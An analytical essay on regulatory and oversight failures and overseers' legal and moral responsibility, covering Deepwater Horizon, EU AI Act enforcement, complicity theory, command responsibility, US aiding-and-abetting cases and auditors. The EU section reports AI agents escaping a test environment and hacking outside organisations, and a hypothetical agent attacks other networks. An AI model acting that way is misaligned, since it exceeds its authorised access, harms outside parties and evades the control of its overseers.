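On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The well released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department.

MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and regulated their safety. A safety rule that slowed drilling could delay that income. The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate concluded in January 2011 that revenue had come to dominate the agency's work. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) quotes a newspaper's summary of the commission's report, according to which neither senior managers nor regulators had properly overseen the companies' risk-taking.

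Some of the failures were in the rules. MMS didn't require a negative pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is leaking, and the crew at Macondo misread that test hours before the explosion. For much of two decades the agency had wanted companies to adopt formal systems for managing safety, but the industry resisted, and the systems stayed voluntary until after the spill.

Other failures involved existing rules. The shear rams on a blowout preventer are blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency, and MMS required BP to show that its rams could do so under the expected pressure. The engineer who approved the drilling permit testified in May 2010 that he hadn't obtained this information and hadn't known he had to. His omission looks very similar to the one in *Berkovitz*. MMS also had a warning from studies it had commissioned in the early 2000s, which raised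 doubts about whether rams could cut pipe in deep water.

MMS also used its discretion carelessly. BP wanted to place a cement plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed, although the usual limit was 1,000 feet. The rules allowed exceptions, and MMS approved BP's plan in less than 90 minutes. The commission found that the agency gave its staff little guidance for judging such requests. Although a quick approval can be sound, the lack of guidance makes it hard to believe that anyone weighed this one properly.

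The conflict of interest was mostly built into the agency, though some officials had their own. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an MMS inspector in Louisiana had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. (That company had nothing to do with Macondo.)

MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and it struggled to match the salaries that oil companies paid engineers. The commission put much of the blame for this on Congress and on presidents of both parties, who had expanded drilling without paying for the oversight it needed. Their share of the blame is large, but a lack of funding doesn't explain why an engineer didn't know the rule he was applying, since giving him a checklist would have cost very little.

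After the spill, the government split MMS into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Safety officials no longer work for an agency that also collects the revenue, although the government as a whole still wants it.

### European enforcement against AI companies

The European Commission now has a similar task with AI. Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. If a model may pose systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control, its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties, and it could not do so until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

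According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to fix a breach or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Together with informal talks, these powers make a fairly complete enforcement pyramid.

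So far the Commission has used the lower levels. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was "very cooperative". The Office sent its first formal requests within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and another sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks. Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend the second set, since the Office turned to formal requests after companies had ignored its invitations.

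Two incidents from the summer are a harder test. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

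The Commission responded to the incidents within weeks of gaining the power to do so, and asked for more detail when the first answers were thin, so this isn't a pattern of inaction.

The European Commission will seldom breach a mandatory rule, because few apply to it. Its own procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), provide that it "may" open proceedings. If the Act's panel of independent scientists formally alerts the AI Office to a risk, however, the Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

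Once the Commission has opened proceedings, it can drop them only by a formal decision. But the regulation doesn't require a decision if proceedings are never opened, so the Commission could choose not to pursue the summer's incidents without explaining why. It could still easily publish its reasons, leaving out trade secrets.

The Commission also has conflicting interests, though political ones. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google in July under a different law. The Commission runs the EU's trade policy as well as enforcing the AI Act. If it delayed an investigation to avoid tariffs, it might be acting in Europe's overall interest, but it would be using a safety power for a purpose the Act didn't give it, much as MMS let revenue influence its decisions on drilling permits. The Commission's promise to place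 more trust in companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, and to focus on whether they follow it, carries a milder risk. The approach is sensible if the AI Office checks that they do, but without those checks companies could sign to avoid scrutiny.

The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models so that it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it. If the Office's leaders know they are short of staff and don't ask for more, they will find it hard to use the shortage as an excuse after a disaster.

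Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act exempts some research, and both companies' models were being tested. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission concludes that the Act doesn't apply, its inaction wouldn't be leniency, because it can't use a power it lacks. It should state that conclusion openly so that legislators can close the gap.

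By early December the evidence didn't support a charge of lax enforcement, since only four months had passed and the Commission had steadily escalated its actions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Her statement will make it harder for the Commission to defend doing nothing if a company releases such a model in breach of the Act. The Commission can keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, even before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach is apparent at first sight.

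### Would liability make regulators too strict?

Many judges and legislators fear that regulators would stop being lenient if they had to pay for the harm their leniency allowed. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a depot will explode this year and cause £20 million of damage. Closing it for repairs would prevent the explosion but cost its owner and customers £1 million. The expected damage is only £200,000 (0.01 × £20 million), so the regulator should probably leave the depot open and look for a cheaper precaution. But if her agency must pay for explosions and not for closures, it saves £200,000 on average by closing the depot. Closing 100 such depots would impose £100 million of losses to prevent, on average, one explosion that would cause £20 million of damage.

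Liability could also undermine the lower levels of the pyramid. An inspector who expects to be sued whenever a warning fails will prefer to impose a fine, and managers who expect a fine will stop telling her about their problems. In 1979, Germany's highest civil court held that bank supervisors could owe duties to depositors. Parliament changed the law in 1984 so that supervisors act only in the public interest, apparently because it shared such worries or because it didn't want the state to pay damages.

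But the calculation assumes that the agency pays whenever leniency leads to harm. If it had to pay only for lax enforcement, Lindqvist's agency would owe nothing for leaving the depot open, because she gave reasons, set conditions and followed up on them. Pryce's agency could have avoided liability by testing the alarm, which is what the public wanted it to do.

Regulators also face pressure not to act. The depot's owner knows what a closure will cost him, and he can sue, complain to a minister or offer someone a job. The worker who will be burned doesn't yet know that he needs protection. Stanley and Wdowin think that a culture of blame makes regulators afraid to act decisively, because the press and politicians may turn on them if something then goes wrong. Some liability for doing too little might offset this pressure.

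This reply works only if courts can tell lax enforcement from leniency after someone has been hurt, when every warning looks obvious. Judges will sometimes get it wrong, and agencies will protect themselves with paperwork that takes inspectors away from depots. The risk is smallest where a regulator broke a mandatory rule, because a court can establish the breach without judging her priorities, and she had no discretion that fear of liability could distort. There is a good case for compensation there and where an official acted in bad faith. For careless but honest decisions within an official's discretion, it seems better to rely on published reasons, independent inquiries and dismissal. These can hold Pryce to account for the ignored complaints without giving Lindqvist a reason to close every depot in her region.

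## Complicity: a failure to supervise as a share in the wrong

Pryce, who ignored four complaints about a fuel depot, neglected his own job. The burned worker might accuse him of something worse, sharing in the owner's wrong. British Columbia makes that kind of accusation when it claims that OpenAI aided and abetted a mass shooting. Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else, so it requires a wrongdoer besides the overseer. Holt may be to blame for a man's loss of speech, but he isn't complicit in it, because a routine update caused the injury and nobody else in the story did anything wrong.

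### Connivance and condoning

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote one of the most detailed accounts of complicity, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). A review in *Ethics & International Affairs* (2013) describes the incident that prompted the book. A young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when he committed rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer made her complicit in any rapes he went on to commit.

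*On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin's short précis of their book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit. Each member of a gang of bank robbers, including the driver, is a co-principal and bears full responsibility. Merely associating with wrongdoers, without contributing anything, falls short of complicity.

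Overseers are most often accused of conniving or condoning. To connive at a wrong is to assent to it tacitly, usually by looking away, and to condone it is to forgive it. Lepora and Goodin don't count either as complicity if it has no effect on the wrong, even if it is unsavoury. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, connivance becomes complicit when, for example, criminals commit another crime because they know that a witness won't report them.

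Suppose Dunmore and Sato inspect tanneries on different rivers. Each finds a hidden pipe through which the owner releases untreated waste once a week, making people downstream ill. Dunmore doesn't want the paperwork, so she leaves the pipe out of her report, and the owner never learns that she saw it. Sato tells the owner of the tannery he inspects that the town needs the jobs and that he won't report anything this year. That owner then switches off his treatment plant and dumps waste every night.

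Both inspectors connive at the dumping. Sato's connivance clearly contributes to it, because the owner dumps more once he knows he is safe. Dunmore encourages nobody. If she were a walker who noticed the pipe from a bridge, Lepora and Goodin might well treat her silence as causally inert. But it was her job to write a report, and a report would have led the agency to seal the pipe, so her failure to write one is one of the causes of the later dumping. Her silence would be causally inert only if a report would have changed nothing, for example because the tannery was closing that week.

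Condoning a wrong usually comes too late to contribute to it. If the tannery owner had already stopped dumping for good when Sato waived the fine, Sato would not have contributed to that dumping. But he might contribute to later dumping if another tannery owner heard about the waived fine and laid his own pipe. An inspector with a reputation for forgiving everything can even contribute to a first offence, because the owner can count on forgiveness before he starts.

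### Scoring the two inspectors

Lepora and Goodin combine four factors into a formula for how much blame (CB) a complicit person deserves:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- **BF** is how bad the main wrong is.
- **RF** is the person's responsibility for contributing. It depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that it was wrong.
- **CF** is the extent of her contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, and whether she could have reversed it.
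- **SP** is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Responsibility multiplies every other factor in blame, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint deserves no blame because she has no responsibility for the act, even though she contributes to the robbery. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to blame but isn't required for it, so a person can be to blame for helping with a wrong even if she hoped it would fail.

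The contribution factor is the hardest to judge. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the wrong couldn't have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if it was necessary for only some of the ways the wrong might have happened. Dunmore's silence is essential if her report would certainly have closed the pipe, but only potentially essential if her agency often loses reports.

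The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Dunmore scores slightly below 1 for responsibility because she hasn't thought much about what her silence allows. Sato gets a low score for shared purpose because he wants the tannery to save money, though he doesn't want anyone to fall ill.

| | Dunmore | Sato |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong (BF) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.8 | 1 |
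| Extent of contribution (CF) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blame (CB) | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The ranking of Sato as worse than Dunmore is more reliable than the ratio between their scores, because Sato scores at least as high on every factor. The ratio doesn't show that Sato is 3.2 times as bad. Someone who signals tolerance also isn't always worse than someone who stays silent. Dunmore might be more blameworthy if Sato's owner had ignored the hint and dumped exactly as before, while Dunmore's silence had let a far more poisonous discharge continue.

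### Criticisms of the account

The review praises the book but calls the framework "a bit clunky". It says some readers may find the approach too liberal or too consequentialist, since Lepora and Goodin think that being complicit can be the best choice in a bad situation. For example, an aid worker who feeds refugees in a camp run by killers may help the killers, yet be right to stay. Lepora and Goodin would still call this a lesser evil that she has to explain, despite her good intentions.

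They also set a very low threshold for complicity, which begins as soon as someone "has a case to answer" and is therefore close to answerability. The reviewer sees the merit of this, because organisations may notice earlier that they are becoming involved in a wrong. But the word then loses much of its force. Almost every inspector has at some point given a company another month to comply, and the company has sometimes used that month to break the rules. We learn little from calling all these inspectors complicit until we know how much blame they deserve.

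Pete Buth and colleagues (2018), who examined three operations by Médecins Sans Frontières, doubt that the concept of complicity helps aid organisations decide whether to stay or leave. They worry that an organisation accused of complicity will focus on its own moral image instead of the people it is supposed to help. Overseers face the same temptation. A safety reviewer who resigns from a reckless company avoids complicity in what it does next, but her replacement may ask fewer questions.

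The formula's second term leaves out the badness of the wrong, so sharing a litterer's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless we build the badness into the score for purpose. The formula also handles ignorance awkwardly. The summary classifies someone who doesn't know that she is contributing as not complicit, but elsewhere she counts as complicit if she should have known. This inconsistency matters for overseers because much of their blame is for things they should have found out.

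### Kutz and joint projects

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person can be complicit in a harm without making a causal difference to it. His example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which so many aircrews took part that the city would have burned even if any one airman had been absent. Kutz holds each airman accountable for what they did together because each intended to do his part in a joint project.

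This matters for an overseer whose approval is a formality. Suppose a reviewer at a chemical company approves a pesticide she knows is dangerous, and the company would have launched it without her approval. Lepora and Goodin can hold her complicit only if her refusal might have made a difference in some realistic scenario. For Kutz, it is enough that she knowingly did her part in launching the product.

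Kutz's account works less well for Dunmore, who shares no project with the tannery owner and might be glad if he went out of business. She was supposed to get in his way. Kutz could still blame her for neglecting her duty, but he would find it hard to say that she took part in the dumping. The causal account suits outside overseers better, while Kutz's account explains more about those who belong to the organisation they oversee.

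### Command responsibility

The law of war is the body of law that most directly makes it a crime to fail to supervise others. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander because of crimes his subordinates committed, even if he neither ordered the crimes nor took part in them.

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War, when they killed prisoners and tens of thousands of civilians. An American military commission charged him with failing to control his troops, without alleging that he had ordered the atrocities. His lawyers said that he hadn't known about them and that American attacks had cut his communications. The commission sentenced him to death. In February 1946 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, holding by six votes to two that a commander must take the measures within his power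 to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to disrupt Yamashita's command and then blamed him for its disorder. The majority didn't say clearly how much a commander had to know.

Later courts and treaties were more precise. In the High Command trial at Nuremberg, American judges required a "personal dereliction", such as a disregard of subordinates' conduct so extreme that it amounted to acquiescence. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, a 1977 treaty made superiors responsible if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have inferred it, and didn't take all feasible measures within their power.

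The current rule at the International Criminal Court (ICC) is Article 28 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*. A prosecutor has to prove that:

1. the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crimes;
2. he had the required knowledge that they were committing crimes or about to do so;
3. he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution; and
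4. the crimes resulted from his failure to control his subordinates properly.

Military commanders face a stricter standard of knowledge than civilian superiors. As the textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* explains, a commander is responsible if he knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes, whereas a civilian superior must have known of them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. For civilians, the crimes must also concern activities within their effective responsibility and control, so a factory director is not responsible under Article 28 for crimes his workers commit at home. The usual justification for the stricter military standard is that commanders lead armed people under close discipline.

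If the hospital's sorting fault had been a crime by Holt's subordinates, leaving the file unopened might have made him liable under the military standard, but not under the civilian one. Brandt, who heard a warning over lunch and then had his files held back, would have come much closer to liability under the civilian standard.

### The Bemba acquittal

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese militia, the MLC, and sent it into the Central African Republic in October 2002 to help the president resist a coup. His soldiers murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 ICC judges convicted him as their commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two (International Justice Monitor, 2018).

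The International Criminal Court's *ICC Appeals Chamber acquits Mr Bemba from charges of war crimes* gives two grounds for the acquittal. The trial judges had convicted him of specific acts outside the charges, and had erred in assessing whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*, the majority thought he was limited as a remote commander because his troops were in another country, where he had less power to investigate. He had taken some steps, including setting up inquiries and trying several soldiers for looting. The trial judges had dismissed these as inadequate, partly because they thought he mainly wanted to protect the militia's reputation.

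The majority held that a commander needn't take every conceivable measure, and that judges mustn't assess his choices with hindsight. Accusers must identify what he should and could have done at the time. Mixed motives don't by themselves make a measure inadequate. *Questions and Answers on the Appeals Judgment in the Bemba case* (2018), also from the Court, records that the two dissenting judges disagreed that the original finding on Bemba's measures was in error.

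The majority's principle seems right, because it is always easy to name one more thing an overseer might have done. An accusation should say which omitted step was possible and reasonable. But the principle can also benefit overseers who are far from the people they supervise. If sending troops abroad makes them harder to control, a commander who foresees this should arrange for investigators before they leave. His limited power afterwards may excuse him for what he couldn't do from home, but it doesn't excuse him for failing to prepare.

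### Accomplice or derelict?

Lawyers disagree about what a commander convicted in this way is guilty of. On one view he shares in his subordinates' crimes, so if they murdered prisoners, he is guilty of murder. On the other, he commits a separate offence of dereliction, and the murders show how serious his neglect was.

The wording of Article 28 favours the first view. As reproduced in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, it makes a superior "criminally responsible for crimes" that his subordinates commit as a result of his failure. It would also be odd to say that a commander who watches a massacre through binoculars, and could stop it by radio, has only done his job badly.

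Mirjan Damaška objects that this view can equate carelessness with deliberate killing. A soldier is guilty of murder only if he intended to kill, or had a state of mind close to that. A colonel who should have known about the killings but didn't would also be called a murderer, without any such intention. Some judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia therefore held that a superior is responsible for his own failure and not for his subordinates' crimes as such.

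Causation is another difficulty. A commander's failure to punish a massacre can't have caused that massacre, just as Sato's waived fine can't have caused dumping that was already over. But such failures may encourage later wrongs. If guilt requires a share in the crime, the commander shares only in the later crimes. A separate offence could cover his failure to punish the first massacre. Lawyers still dispute whether Article 28 requires causation, and Elena Li, writing on the ICC Forum, calls the question relatively novel.

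German law offers a sensible compromise. A superior who knowingly lets his subordinates commit an international crime faces punishment for that crime. One who fails to supervise them, even through carelessness, commits a lesser offence with a maximum sentence of a few years. This distinction separates Adeyemi, who saw the fault in the software and went home, from Holt, who never looked. Cases that fall between the two, such as Brandt's, remain hard.

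### Overseers outside the army

Command responsibility applies to superiors, and many overseers aren't superiors. A chief executive can order employees to stop, but an outside auditor has no authority over them. A regulator can close a factory without being in charge of anyone who works there. Extending the doctrine to auditors and regulators would make them criminally liable for the acts of people they couldn't discipline or dismiss.

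The duty to take reasonable measures transfers better. It depends on the power a person actually has and can include referring a matter to the competent authorities, so it suits an overseer like Varga, who can only warn others. The difference between duty and guilt also transfers. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* warns against confusing a commander's duties under the laws of war with his criminal responsibility, because the duties are broader.

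Article 28 doesn't fit an overseer of software, because it requires subordinates who commit crimes. A program can do what would be criminal if a person did it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but current law doesn't treat a program as capable of the intention that most crimes require. *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons.

If a commander's guilt is a share in someone else's crime, there is no crime here for him to share in. A separate offence of dereliction could still apply. Legislators could make it a crime for someone in charge of a dangerous system to ignore clear signs that it was about to injure people and fail to take reasonable measures. They would have to define the harm directly, because they couldn't rely on the definition of a subordinate's crime.

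An overseer of AI can be complicit in a human wrong even though the AI itself isn't a wrongdoer. Suppose an executive releases an agent although tests show that it attacks other companies' networks, and a safety reviewer agrees to leave the tests out of her report. She is complicit in the executive's wrong because her silence helps him release the agent. If nobody behaved recklessly and the agent failed in a way that no test had revealed, there may be no wrong for her to be complicit in, though she may still have to explain how she supervised the agent.

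### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

Early on New Year's Day 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that lets victims recover damages from anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and hadn't done enough to remove it.

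In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". If any assistance were enough, someone who watched a robbery without calling the police could become an accomplice, and a telephone company could be liable for drug deals its customers arranged by phone.

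He contrasted the companies with Linda Hamilton, whose partner was a burglar. She lived with him for five years, kept the books for his stolen goods and falsified her tax returns. He killed a man during a break-in. She wasn't there and apparently didn't know about it, but in *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) a court held her liable for the death because she had knowingly supported all his burglaries and violence was a foreseeable risk of burglary.

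The social media companies' relationship with ISIS was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". They gave it no special treatment. Their algorithms recommended its videos to people likely to watch them, as they did with cookery videos. The plaintiffs didn't allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms, or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. Their theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

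The Court weighed knowledge and assistance on a sliding scale. A defendant who gives direct and unusual help may be liable on weaker evidence of intent, while one who does little is liable only if the intent is much clearer. Lepora and Goodin's formula would probably give the companies a small positive score, because the companies knew about ISIS and their platforms helped it somewhat. The law sets a higher threshold, which someone who did almost nothing will seldom reach without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose.

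Thomas wrote that inaction can be culpable where there is an independent duty to act, and that the plaintiffs' case might have been stronger if they had found one. An overseer has such a duty by definition, at least to whoever appointed her. But Thomas added that even a duty to remove ISIS wouldn't have turned the companies' "distant inaction" into knowing and substantial assistance. An overseer can therefore breach a duty to prevent a wrong without helping someone commit it.

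### What *Cox v. Sony* changes

In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, music companies sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices that people were using particular connections to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

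All nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to the infringement. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intends people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that the ruling seemingly abandons the test of knowledge plus material contribution, which appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

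The majority relied on copyright precedents and didn't cite *Taamneh*, so *Cox* doesn't replace the test for aiding and abetting in other fields. But as in *Taamneh*, the justices refused to treat knowing inaction as participation, and in copyright law *Cox* goes further. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that a provider could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who admitted that his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

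Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson would have applied *Taamneh* and still found for Cox. The notices identified an internet connection but not the person using it, who might have been anyone in a household or a university hall. On Sotomayor's reading, more specific knowledge could make a difference. A court can't infer an intention to help from mere indifference, but it can if someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, even if the giver wanted nobody hurt.

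### What a plaintiff must show beyond inaction

After these cases, a plaintiff who accuses an overseer of aiding and abetting needs evidence of more than knowledge and silence. The most useful evidence would show that the overseer:

- knew about a particular wrong or wrongdoer, and not just that some people misuse the service;
- did something to help, such as encouraging the wrongdoer, giving him special treatment or supplying something unusually dangerous; and
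- meant the help to succeed, or knew so much that a court can infer this.

The help should also be connected to the harm the plaintiff suffered. A defendant can be liable for everything a criminal group does only if the defendant's assistance was pervasive and systematic, as Hamilton's was.

OpenAI's failure to call the police is a poor basis for an aiding-and-abetting claim over Tumbler Ridge. The company banned the user's account, which is hard to reconcile with wanting her to succeed. A claim about what ChatGPT wrote to her would involve more active conduct. In *Taamneh*, Thomas treated the platforms' algorithms as passive infrastructure because they sorted other people's content without regard to what it was. A chatbot composes its own answers, so a court might see them as assistance, though the plaintiffs would still have to show a culpable state of mind at the company. *Taamneh* also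 interprets one federal statute, and Jackson warned in her concurrence that its principles don't necessarily carry over to other contexts.

A negligence claim avoids some of these problems, because the plaintiff needn't show that the overseer took part in anyone else's wrong. Because Dunmore gave the owner no help, people who fell ill below her tannery would do better to claim negligence, if the law held that she owed them a duty of care. Sato is more exposed to a charge of aiding and abetting, because he told the owner that he wouldn't report the dumping, and a court could treat this as encouragement. He might still escape liability if he honestly expected the owner to stop.

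## Assurance: auditors, certifiers and evaluators whose approval others rely on

Some overseers provide assurance, which means they examine a system and tell other people whether it meets a standard. They can't order anyone to change it. Auditors do this for company accounts, certifiers for medical devices, and now outside evaluators for AI models. An overseer who wrongly passes a system seems to have contributed more to any resulting harm than one who never examined it.

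### Approval as an act

Marsh, the lift inspector, stayed at home instead of examining a cable that later snapped. Suppose he also signed a certificate recording a full inspection. The building's owner had planned to ask another firm about a grinding noise, but she cancels the appointment when she sees the certificate. A tenant who had been taking the stairs goes back to using the lift.

If Marsh had merely stayed at home, he could have said that he let the accident happen. But he acted by signing the certificate, and so vouched for a claim that other people used. Philippa Foot might still say that he allowed the harm, since the cable had already cracked and he only removed a barrier to the accident. By the English judges' test, however, he made matters worse, because the owner would have called someone else if Marsh had never been involved. He is closer to the firefighters who switched off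 the sprinklers than to those who couldn't find a hydrant.

This argument depends on somebody relying on the approval. If the owner had put the certificate in a drawer and would have run the lift anyway, Marsh's lie would not have contributed to the accident. The argument also does not show that every wrong approval is blameworthy. An inspector who examines the cable properly, misses the crack and records how often his method misses cracks has also approved a dangerous lift, but he can justify his conduct to the injured passenger.

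People can rely on an approval they have never seen. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed and injured a passenger. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. The aircraft couldn't lawfully have flown without his approval, so it made no difference that the passenger hadn't read the paperwork.

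Judges are less willing to compensate people whose loss is financial. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a company bought shares in a firm after the firm's auditors had approved its accounts, and later claimed that the accounts had hidden a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the buyer no duty of care, because auditors report to shareholders to help them supervise the directors, not to help investors decide what to buy. An evaluator therefore needs to know the purpose of its approval as well as whether it is correct.

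### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make people liable for misconduct they could have prevented but did not mainly commit or benefit from. A gatekeeper prevents misconduct by withholding cooperation, as when an accountant refuses to sign false accounts. Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, and others to chaperones, who stay with a client and watch what it does. An evaluator who tests a model before its release is more like a bouncer, while one who works inside the company for months is more like a chaperone.

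He thought gatekeeper liability works when four conditions hold:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties don't deter the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to stop it, such as a reputation to protect.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. The law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

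The third condition fails if a company can replace a strict gatekeeper with a lenient one, or do without one. The fourth fails if nobody knows how to find the fault. AI evaluators face both problems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, as saying it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings.

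Payment by the inspected party also weakens the third condition. The partner who signs the accounts may depend on one client for a career, even if the audit firm has a thousand clients and in theory wouldn't risk its reputation for any one of them. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. It approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed after this became public.

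The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as breaking the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent were. For half the plants in their experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. The experiment shows that auditors who had been passing nearly every plant could measure accurately when their income no longer depended on the plant's owner. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool.

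### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. EU law allowed it to sell them only if a "notified body", usually a private certifier, had approved its quality system. PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The firm visited the factory repeatedly but gave notice, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women worldwide already had the implants.

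Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have found the fraud if they had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a certifier. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations, including checking whether the certificate should stand.

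In *Defective medical devices*, the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) stress another part of the ruling, that the notified body's role is to protect the end users of devices. This answers the objection that TÜV worked only for PIP, but it doesn't settle whether TÜV must pay the women, since the court left liability to national law.

Like the rule for Delaware directors before *Caremark*, the ruling lets certifiers wait until something makes them suspicious. It has the same weakness, because a certifier that never checks the invoices is unlikely to find evidence that would oblige it to check them. European legislators seem to have agreed that this was a problem, since rules they adopted in 2017 require notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

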